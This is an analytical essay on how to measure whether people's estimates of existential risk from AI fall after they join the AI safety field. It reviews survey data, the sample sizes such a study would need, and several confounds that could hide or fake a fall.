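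*Forecasting AI Progress* shows how many people a study can lose. In 2019, its researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first survey in 2016. They received 84 replies, of which 49 were usable and could be matched to earlier answers. The 84 had mostly similar backgrounds to the others, although fewer had been undergraduates in Asia (14% against 29%). But similar backgrounds don't rule out the possibility that people who had changed their minds were less likely to reply. With only 49 people, even a 14-year shift in their forecast for human-level AI was not statistically significant.

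Willingness to answer may also depend on people's ties to the field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these respondents less weight to correct for the difference hardly changed the panel's overall results. A study of drift can't assume that uneven response would matter as little, because whether people still feel tied to the field is likely to be related to how their risk estimates have changed.

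Researchers can calculate how much the entrants who don't reply could change the result. If 80 of 100 entrants reply and show no change, the average change across all 100 would still match the predicted drift if the other 20 had each fallen by 2.3 log-odds.

### How many people it would take

The usual formula for comparing the average change in two groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of changes / drift)².

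The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference when none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In the main example, with σ at 1.5, ρ at 0.8 and all the noise removed, the drift is 0.47.

The standard deviation of changes is harder to know. Losing estimation noise contributes a variance of (1−ρ)σ², or 0.45. If survey noise contributes another 0.45 and nothing else makes people's changes differ, the total variance is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.95, which gives a sample size of 65 people per group. With that much survey noise, someone who believes the risk is 35% will write a number between 25% and 46% about two times in three.

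If learning removes only half the noise, the drift is half as large, and the study needs about four times as many people, or 260 per group, assuming their changes vary as much as before. The noise share matters about as much. If learning removes all the noise, the study needs 130 people per group when ρ is 0.9 and only 26 when ρ is 0.5, assuming survey noise again contributes as much as the lost estimation noise.

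More survey noise would also raise the number of people needed, to about 360 per group if noise made up half the variance in answers. Someone who believed the risk was 35% would then often write anything from 11% to 71%, which seems too erratic for people about to change careers over the question. Averaging four answers from each person on each occasion would reduce the number needed to about 115 per group, if their errors were independent.

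The slope test needs more people than this. Even if researchers knew the survey noise exactly, they would need around 460 entrants to detect a slope of −0.2, because entrants' beliefs are so similar. About 70 people would be enough in the comparison group, which is another reason to measure the slope there.

These numbers count only people who answer both surveys, and entrants must be surveyed before they join the field. If one in ten people who take an introductory course later enter the field, 65 entrants require 650 people at the start. If only 24% of them answer the later survey, as in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the study needs about 2,700 people at the start. That is a lot for one course, but several courses together might recruit that many over a few years.

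### Where the data could come from

Application forms for AI safety courses and fellowships are the most promising source of data. They reach people before entry and record their names, so a researcher could link each person's answers to later ones. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post that brings together several surveys, includes 61 responses about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship, so one more question on the course's forms would have recorded their risk estimates at about the point of entry.

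In a comment on the post, an organizer of Alignment Jams, short events at which people try out safety research, offers to share surveys of participants' attitudes before and after the first two events. This is the right form of data, but it covers too short a time for much noise to disappear. The data would also be anonymous, which protects the participants, but unless the organizers have kept a list of who gave which answer, nobody can ask the same people again in three years. Future surveys should ask participants at the start for permission to keep such a list.

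The Forecasting Research Institute can already link each panel member's answers over time, because it has surveyed the same experts monthly since June 2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first time the institute repeated a question from the opening round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Most of the panel would make a good comparison group for measuring the effect of news, since its members follow AI closely and answer on the same dates.

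The panel would be much less useful for finding entrants. Its tag for effective altruism, which Murphy and colleagues describe as deliberately broad, covers anyone whose work focuses on AI safety and anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement. Most of the tagged members probably entered the field before the panel began. About 240 of the 339 experts had no such tie, and if one in twenty of them joined AI safety during the study, there would be 12 entrants.

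Older surveys may include people who later joined the field and have now worked in it for years. For example, some of the machine learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys have presumably moved into AI safety since then. If the organizers kept a record of who gave which answers, they could find these people and ask them again. Asking current members of the field what they used to think would be easier, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones, so this would probably hide part of any fall.

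## What existing before-and-after data show

No published study seems to have asked people for their risk estimates before they joined the AI safety field and again some years later. The closest data come from a course that recorded who joined the field but not their risk estimates, from groups who gave estimates twice without changing careers in between, and from surveys of the field in different years that did not track individuals.

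The best record of people entering the field comes from BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* traces the careers of 342 participants. According to their application forms, 18 were already working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. After surveying alumni in January 2024 and searching online profiles, BlueDot counted 123 working on it more or less full-time.

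If the form had also asked for a risk estimate, this one course would have supplied about 105 entrants, more than the 65 per group a study needs in the main example. It would also have supplied a comparison group of 219 people, though they too had chosen to take the course. BlueDot knows who all these people are and could still ask what they think now, but it would have to rely on their memories for what they thought in 2022.

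A course may not change anyone's estimate much. In *Thread: Reflections on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course?*, one participant calls the course worthwhile but regrets that it spent so little time on arguments for and against existential risk from AI, "so it didn't change my mind much".

The Forecasting Research Institute has more answers from the same people over time, but few of those people were entering the field. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages of its 2022 tournament, from June to October. Neither group persuaded the other much about AI. The institute has since asked its monthly panel to estimate the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. This is closer to a risk estimate than the panel's question about 50 deaths, and the institute could use the answers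 as a baseline if it repeats the question.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The most detailed record of people changing their estimates comes from an adversarial collaboration that the institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, spent eight weeks debating 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person tried to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

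Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, the gap between the medians shrank by about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3.

With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's forecast. The same concerned participant was the median both times, so the fall from 25% to 20% reflects only that person's revision. The individual forecasts are more informative. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised theirs.

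| Estimate at the start | Estimate at the end | Change in log-odds | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | −0.42 | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | −1.25 | Growing public attention makes a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | −0.29 | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | −0.34 | *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than thought |
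| 21% | 18% | −0.19 | Regulation now seemed likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | −0.53 | None |
| 35%, 30%, 30%, 10%, 9% | Same | 0 | |

The group's average estimate, computed in log-odds, fell by 0.27 in only eight weeks, from about 24% to 19%. That drop is more than half the drift in the main example.

But most of the fall doesn't look like drift. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk, and they account for 57% of the total fall. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. The participant who went from 65% to 55% had only moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which would still count as permanent disempowerment. Only the participant who had misjudged the fate of other human species, who accounts for 11% of the fall, described something like estimation noise, an error that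 a little more reading corrected. People don't always know why they changed their minds, though, and someone who had been losing confidence in an old argument might credit the latest news instead.

The size of the fall also makes drift an unlikely explanation. The group started 1.8 units of log-odds above a population mean of 5%. Drift could explain the whole fall only if participants had lost about three-quarters of their estimation noise during the project with ρ at 0.8, or nearly a third with ρ at 0.5. Many of them worked on the subject for a living. If a participant had already spent 500 hours thinking about it, another 31 hours would remove only about 6% of the noise, which would lower the estimate by 0.02 units of log-odds with ρ at 0.8. An hour with a well-informed opponent may remove more noise than an hour of ordinary reading, but probably not ten times as much.

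Estimates that started higher fell slightly further, as the slope test predicts. The slope was −0.12 (standard error 0.10), but it is zero without the participant whose estimate went from 60% to 30%.

The recruitment method also produces some regression to the mean. The organizers chose skeptics who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and some of those answers will have been low by accident. This regression should mostly have happened between the tournament and the project's first forecast. Two skeptics started above 1%, at 3% and 1.5%, although the new question also covered collapse. The organizers picked the concerned participants on recommendation, expecting them to be above 10%, but three of the 11 were not. Since nobody was chosen for their first answer in the project, careless first answers can't explain much of the later fall. Noise in people's actual beliefs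 could still have contributed in both groups.

Regression to the mean should have raised the skeptics' estimates. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Whether the average rose depends on one person, who went from one in 100 million to one in a million. Excluding the typing error, the average rose by 0.37 in log-odds with that person and fell by 0.10 without them.

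This skeptic's reason was conservation of expected evidence. On a call, the skeptic had said there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any revision would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic then concluded that the forecast must already be too low. Another skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. These are the two corrections a rational entrant could make without new facts about AI. None of the concerned participants who explained their changes mentioned the skeptics' lower forecasts.

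News also changed some estimates. The participant who halved a 60% estimate cited a public statement on AI risk by leading figures in the field, because it made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely. One skeptic raised a forecast partly after hearing how worried people like Geoffrey Hinton were. Similar news therefore brought a high estimate and a low one closer together without correcting a mistake in either. Someone comparing entrants with outsiders over those two months could have mistaken this for drift.

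Both groups could summarize the other side's best arguments well, yet they still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to general attitudes. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. Such attitudes belong to the lasting component, which suggests that most of the distance between the two camps isn't noise. This is weaker evidence about ρ among people who are considering joining the field, because they differ from each other much less.

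The project also included a small test of drift, a forecasting question on whether, by 2030, at least three of five named safety researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their own estimates had halved. For someone at 35%, halving is a fall of 0.93 in log-odds, twice the drift in the main example, so the answer could easily be no even if all five drifted as predicted. For the concerned group, this was the second most informative of the 37 questions, which suggests that drift could spread, since people in the field would take their colleagues' falling estimates as a reason to lower their own.

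### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin both drew out Soares's case and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after.

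Respondents' mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. How their estimates changed depended on how much they already knew.

| Familiarity with arguments about AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
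| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The sizes of these changes fit the earlier account of how fast people learn, in which new considerations matter most to people who have encountered few before. Their directions don't fit the drift, because if some newcomers had come because their estimates happened to be too high, further learning should have lowered those estimates. Instead, newcomers' estimates rose the most.

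This is weak evidence against the drift, because an hour spent mostly with one side's best advocate shifts people's estimates in a common direction rather than removing noise from them. The size of that shift is unknown because there was no comparison group. An audience that spent the hour with a well-known skeptic might have moved just as far the other way. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after such a talk, even anonymously.

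The event may be better evidence of how noise gets into estimates, since one persuasive evening raised newcomers' estimates by 12 points on average. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, and people who are more worried and more confident are presumably more likely to consider a career in the field. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can ask the same people again a year later to see how much of the 12-point increase lasted.

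The two experts who moved down, by about 20 points each, are the only hint of a fall among people who knew the subject well. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, for instance that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But two people out of ten are weak evidence (p = 0.25). Attendees also described their own expertise, and only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, and someone who heard nothing new might have felt like an expert. This could produce the pattern in the table even if familiarity had no effect.

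Starting estimates did not predict who shifted, although the drift should be largest among people who start highest. However, the survey could hardly have detected this pattern. People chose one of seven brackets, such as 40–60%, and 61% chose the same one twice. Someone in the 40–60% bracket who experienced the full drift of the main example, 0.47 in log-odds, would have dropped into the next bracket down only if they had started below about 52%. One hour would have produced a small fraction of that drift. People could also remember their answers from an hour earlier, so the careless variation that would normally make high answers fall was probably small too.

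### What the least worried experts know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of whom were academics. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the other experts.

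Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, learning about that research raises people's estimates, and this shared increase could hide the downward drift.

But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. In an invented group of 100 researchers, 40 are worried. Half of the worried ones read about AI safety, and so do a quarter of the others. Of the 35 readers, 20 (57%) are worried, compared with 31% of the 65 non-readers, though nobody has changed their mind. If reading then reassures five of the 20 worried readers and alarms nobody, 43% of readers are still worried. A survey would still find that people who know more worry more, even though learning only reduced worry.

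So a survey taken at one time can't show whether learning raises estimates, lowers them or has no effect. Field's correlation is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of this probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people at most, who know the vocabulary from their jobs and disagreed much more strongly than others that the risks are overstated.

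Field's survey also included a small experiment. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth, the control, was an ordinary news article about AI safeguards. Opinions moved slightly toward more concern, but too little to rule out chance, and very different passages produced similar responses. Random assignment and a control make this a better design than the Harvard survey for measuring how a text affects people. However, the experiment lasted only minutes and didn't ask for probabilities, so at most it shows that one short text does little to change experts' opinions.

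### Comparing surveys from different years

The field has surveyed itself several times, so one might look for a change in estimates across the surveys. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). Their median estimate was 20% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and 30% for the chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders of the field was 25%.

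The 2026 median is 0.29 higher in log-odds than the median for Bensinger's first question and 0.25 lower than the median for his second. The three questions all differ somewhat. The 2026 question covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100, while Bensinger's cover a future drastically worse than it might have been, which could happen without extinction or disempowerment. The respondents also differ, since Bensinger wrote to researchers at a handful of organizations and the 2026 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk.

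Asking the same question each time would not solve the problem, because the field keeps taking in new people. Suppose everyone joins at 35% and falls to 25% within five years, as in the main example with ρ at 0.8. In 2021 the field has 100 members, half of them new and half already at 25%, so the average estimate is 30%. By 2026 all 100 are at 25%, and 200 newcomers have joined at 35%. The average has risen to about 32%, although nobody's estimate rose and 50 people's fell by ten percentage points. Without new recruits, the same individual changes would have lowered the average to 25%.

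In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would answer above 10% on a question close to the first one in his 2021 survey. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58%) did. He thought the difference partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also took it as a reason to doubt his original guess. Comparing one person's guess with 19 survey replies can't show that anybody's estimate fell.

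Respondents' comments are more useful, because they bear on the noise share. Even though they worked on AI risk, many wrote that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently if they spent more time on the question. They did not say in which direction their answers would change. Some of the instability was in how they read the question rather than in what they believed. One respondent gave 50% to the second question but said a narrower reading would make it more like 15%, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds.

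Estimates outside the field have changed a lot too. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that AI researchers' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019. That is a drop of 0.95 in log-odds, twice the drift in the main example, in a group that did not go to work on AI safety. The study's comparison of the 49 people who answered both times covers only timelines, so it can't show whether the median risk estimate fell because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

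Bensinger's survey could still become a before-and-after study. He removed respondents' names from the spreadsheet he published, so he must have had them. If he kept them, he could ask the same 44 people the same two questions again. Most had already joined the field by 2021, so part of any drift in their estimates would have happened before they first answered. But they have had five more years to learn, and he could also ask those who have since left.

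## What it would mean if estimates did not fall

Suppose a study follows entrants and a comparison group for three years. The entrants average 35% when they join and still average 35% at the end, and the comparison group stays at 5%. It is tempting to conclude that the entrants did not join because of noise, but this follows only if four other things are true:

1. Any noise that led people to join was still in their estimates when they answered the first survey.
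2. Three years in the field would have removed a good part of that noise.
3. Nothing else raised the entrants' estimates relative to the comparison group's.
4. The study was large enough to detect a fall, and it reached the people who had left the field.

This is a common problem in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has testable consequences only in combination with background beliefs, so when a prediction fails, one of those beliefs may be wrong rather than the hypothesis.

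Even if all four are true, the conclusion is only about noise, which is error that learning removes. Suppose the entrants' 35% comes entirely from a book they all trust and will go on trusting. If the book is wrong and the evidence supports 5%, their estimates are 30 points too high, but they will stay at 35% just as they would if the book were right. A study of drift would get the same result in both cases.

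*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a small example of estimates not falling. People who had read a lot about AI risk came to the Harvard talk with about the same estimates as people who had read little. If the talk attracted people whose estimates were too high by chance, and reading corrects such errors, the well-read should have had lower estimates. The evidence is weak, because people who had read a lot and stopped worrying may not have come. But the other possible explanations for estimates not falling would also apply to a proper study of people entering the field.

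### Entrants who knew more

Entrants may have joined because of evidence that holds up, like the engineer who understands why current safety methods fail. If so, the comparison group's estimates should rise toward the entrants' as its members learn the same things. In the study above, the comparison group's estimates stayed at 5%, which counts against this explanation unless its members never learned what the entrants knew.

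Subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide this. If the comparison group rises from 5% to 20% while entrants stay at 35%, entrants fall by 1.56 in log-odds relative to the comparison group. That is more than three times the drift in the main example, although the entrants' estimates may have contained no noise. Researchers should report each group's change separately. They should also give the comparison group the best replies to the arguments, since people who read only alarming essays might become more worried even if the essays are wrong.

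### Entrants who had already corrected their estimates

If entrants had properly shrunk their estimates before joining, learning would have no noise left to remove. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in a report that the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%. Superforecasters who reviewed the report put it at 1%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says he moved only somewhat toward their figure, partly because he had already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk than he did.

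A survey could check for this by asking entrants, when they join, what estimate they would give based on the arguments alone and what they believe after taking other people's opinions into account. Entrants who have corrected for noise should give a lower answer to the second question. It would also help to ask what they think other people believe, because someone who is wrong about that will adjust their estimate toward the wrong average.

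There is some evidence that worried people misjudge the average estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. If they shrank their own estimates toward this mistaken average, they would settle on higher estimates than if they had known the real one, as Omar did when he shrank his first impression toward 20% when the population mean was 5%. If many entrants lower their estimates when they see the real average, they had not fully corrected for noise before joining.

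### No feedback

Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, people who estimate AI risk don't find out whether 35% was a good estimate, so they could work in the field for years without learning much about how good their estimates are. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, says that long-term debates tend to stall because there are no reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims.

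Forecasts do change when feedback comes quickly. A survey about AI progress in 2025 asked people to predict the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median prediction was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced a much better score by its model o3, and about 10% too high afterward.

Karger and colleagues suggest that neither side persuaded the other in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but the same pattern would appear if those proponents thought, perhaps correctly, that the danger will come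 from systems nobody has built yet.

Estimates may have failed to fall because entrants learned little about the risk. Researchers could test this by comparing people whose job is to work out how likely a catastrophe is with people who spend three years writing code for experiments. The first group should learn more about the risk, so if only their estimates fall, the second group's estimates probably still contain the noise they had on joining. Researchers could also ask entrants to explain their estimates on joining and three years later. Someone who gives the same reasons in the same words has probably not learned much about the question.

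### Mistakes the whole field shares

Entrants may learn a lot and still keep a mistaken worldview. Field found that AI experts' opinions fall into two clusters, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Experts who think future AI systems will be tools without their own goals also tend to think that people can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. If the views in a cluster like this depend on a wrong assumption, reading more papers by people who share that assumption won't correct it.

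If safety researchers share a mistaken worldview, the knowledge that could correct it may be outside the field. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew less than other experts about some standard machine learning methods. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and nothing in it shows that their worldview is the wrong one. The other experts could just as easily have a mistaken worldview that keeps their estimates too low.

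Mistakes shared across the field should show up when its members learn from sources outside it. A fellowship could choose some members by lottery to work for a year at a company that builds AI products or in a university economics department. If their estimates fell while their colleagues' stayed at 35%, the field's own reading was probably failing to correct a shared mistake. The result would be hard to interpret if the host institution pressured its visitors to worry less, so it would help to send people to several places.

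Another sign would be estimates that depend on how people came into the field. If entrants who learned about AI risk from one book average 50%, those who learned about it from a university course average 20%, and neither average has changed three years later, at least one group has a lasting error. People with different temperaments may prefer different introductions, but that could explain the gap only if temperament also affects their estimates.

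### Colleagues and careers

Learning might lower entrants' estimates while something else raises them by the same amount. Someone who has moved to a new city for an AI safety job has reasons not to decide that the danger is small, and most of her new friends will think it is large. People who build AI for a living have the opposite incentive, so if the comparison group consists of machine learning researchers, their estimates may fall for reasons unrelated to evidence. This would hide a fall among the entrants.

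For instance, learning might lower the entrants' average by 0.47 in log-odds, as in the main example, while social pressure raises it by 0.3, leaving a net fall of 0.17. If social pressure lowers the comparison group's average by 0.17, the study will find no difference between the groups.

The slope among entrants could partly reveal this. If pressure raises everyone's estimate by the same amount, the entrants with the highest estimates will still fall relative to the others. But if people move toward their office's average, the highest estimates will fall and the lowest will rise even though none of the noise in them has gone away.

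A better test would compare people with different colleagues. Fellowships often match each newcomer with a mentor, and they could do this at random among mentors with similar skills but different risk estimates. If newcomers' estimates move toward their mentors', colleagues influence estimates. Some of that movement could be learning, since mentors also pass on arguments, but newcomers who learn arguments should be able to state them.

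To test whether career stakes keep estimates high, researchers could look at people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their views, such as the collapse of FTX, a funder, in 2022. If their estimates fell soon after they left, even though they had learned nothing new, their jobs had probably been keeping the estimates high. People who left because they had stopped worrying would not be a fair test.

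### How much a missing fall should count

Suppose half of the selection excess is noise, and three years of learning removes half of that noise. With the main example's excess of 2.33, entrants' estimates should fall by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.33, or 0.58 in log-odds, relative to the comparison group. Suppose the study instead finds a difference of zero with a standard error of 0.3, roughly what 20 people per group would give.

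To weigh this result, one compares how probable it would be under each hypothesis. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* calls the ratio of the two probabilities a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. If the study's error is normally distributed with standard error s, the probability of observing a difference x when the true difference is d is proportional to

exp(−(x−d)² / 2s²).

When x is zero, this equals 1 under the no-noise hypothesis, because d is also zero. Under the other hypothesis, d is −0.583 before rounding, which gives exp(−0.583² / 0.18), or 0.15. A result of zero is therefore about 6.6 times as probable if there was no noise. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the study should now give "no noise" a probability of 87%.

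But noise may also have led people to join and not gone away since. For example, entrants who joined because they misread a chart may still be misreading it. This hypothesis also predicts a difference of zero, so the likelihood ratio between it and "no noise" is exactly 1, and the study does not favor either. Someone who started by giving each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third should end with 46.5% for no noise, 46.5% for noise that never goes away, and 7% for noise that has half gone. Their probability that noise led people to join would fall only from 67% to 54%.

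The next table gives the ratio for other assumptions, with the same standard error of 0.3.

| Noise share of selection excess | Share of noise gone | Predicted difference | How strongly a result of zero favors "no noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | −1.17 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.58 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 20% | 100% | −0.47 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 20% | 50% | −0.23 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Any | 0% | 0 | 1 to 1 |

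Nobody would know in advance how much of the noise had gone. If noise makes up half of the excess, and any share of that noise from none to all is equally likely to have gone, the result favors "no noise" by only about 3 to 1. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* treats ratios between 1/3 and 3 as too weak to tell the hypotheses apart, so this result is on the border.

A larger study would help in most of these cases. With 65 people per group, the ratio in the fourth row rises from 1.4 to 2.7, and with 260 it rises to about 50. The last row stays the same however many people are in the study.

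Researchers often read too much into null results like this one. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* reanalyzed findings that had not reached statistical significance. Only a fifth of them supported the hypothesis of no effect, and nearly two-thirds were too imprecise to support either an effect or no effect.

Choosing the hypotheses before seeing the data also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares "no tendency either way" with whichever hypothesis fits the data best. For the two experts who lowered their estimates, the probability of two falls is 1 if every change is downward and 1/4 if changes are equally likely to go either way, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of a fall. But the best-fitting hypothesis always fits at least as well as any other, so this method could never produce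 evidence that estimates don't fall.

An experiment could distinguish "no noise" from "noise that never goes away". An introductory course could randomly assign half of its participants to read an alarming essay in the first week and a good reply in the eighth, and the other half to read them in the opposite order. By the end, everyone will have read both, so any remaining gap between the two halves' estimates comes from the order of reading, which is noise. If that gap persists three years later among those who join the field, noise can last. If there is no gap at the end of the course, this kind of noise is small, though there could be other kinds.

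### If estimates did fall

A fall would be just as easy to misread, because good news could also lower entrants' estimates. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2% for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both medians, considers only these two scenarios, and lowers the chance of rapid progress from 90% to 50%. Their overall estimate should fall from 9.2% to 6%. This fall of 0.46 in log-odds is about as large as the drift in the main example, but noise plays no part in it.

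A comparison group corrects for good news only if its members hear the news during the study. Progress in safety research is a problem because the people who make it hear about it first. An entrant who spends three years on a method for detecting deceptive AI systems and finds that it works better than expected should become less worried. Outsiders who read about it two years later will become less worried too, but only after the study has ended.

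People might also get used to a frightening idea. Someone who lay awake over AI in the first month may feel calm by the third year and give a lower estimate without a new reason. The same change should occur among people who were just as frightened but never joined, but not in a comparison group of people who were never frightened. A survey could ask separately how worried people feel and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If worry fades before estimates fall, even among entrants who have learned little, getting used to the idea is the likelier explanation.

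In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk, so good news probably lowers some people's estimates.

Even if noise caused the fall, the population mean could still be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 50%, but most people say 5% because they share a misunderstanding that work in the field does not correct. With ρ at 0.8, entrants who lose their noise will fall from 35% to 25%, further from the right answer. They will not keep falling to 5%, because losing the noise only takes them to 25%. The remaining gap is a lasting difference, and such a difference could reflect either knowledge or error.

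### Near-term accuracy

If entrants' estimates stay high, the entrants may be right, or they may be failing to revise estimates that are too high. One way to tell is to check how well they predict events that happen within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was partly intended for this, and outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares people's accuracy on those questions with their long-run risk forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

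Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but experts were more accurate about AI progress. On four measures of it, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

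This favors the more worried group a little. However, domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, and were less accurate there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may just expect technology to advance quickly, which was a better guess for AI than for hydrogen. Neither group did better than extending existing trends.

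The participants in the forecasting survey that Epoch AI analyzed are more like the people who join AI safety. Three-quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, and their errors on other questions went in both directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

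Worried people underestimated revenue by half, so they don't exaggerate everything about AI. The analysis compared the accuracy of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with that of people who expected it later, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). However, it did not compare worried forecasters with less worried ones on the same questions.

A deeper problem with near-term tests is that they mostly concern things the two sides agree about. Carlsmith's report multiplies the probabilities of six premises. The first three are that advanced AI will be possible, that people will have reasons to build it, and that making it safe will be much harder than making it unsafe. The superforecasters who reviewed the report were more confident of these than Carlsmith was, giving them a combined probability of 42% to his 21%. The other three are that AI systems will cause great damage,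 that the damage will grow until humanity loses power altogether, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Given the first three, the superforecasters put the combined probability of the others at 0.5%, and Carlsmith put it at about 25%. Someone could therefore predict every benchmark score until 2030 and still be wrong by a factor of 50 about the probability of the last three premises.

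Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* supports the same conclusion. The two sides would have learned little about who was right from progress in many AI capabilities or from near-term economic effects. The worried participants cared most about developments in alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Researchers who want to know whether entrants are right should ask them about those subjects.

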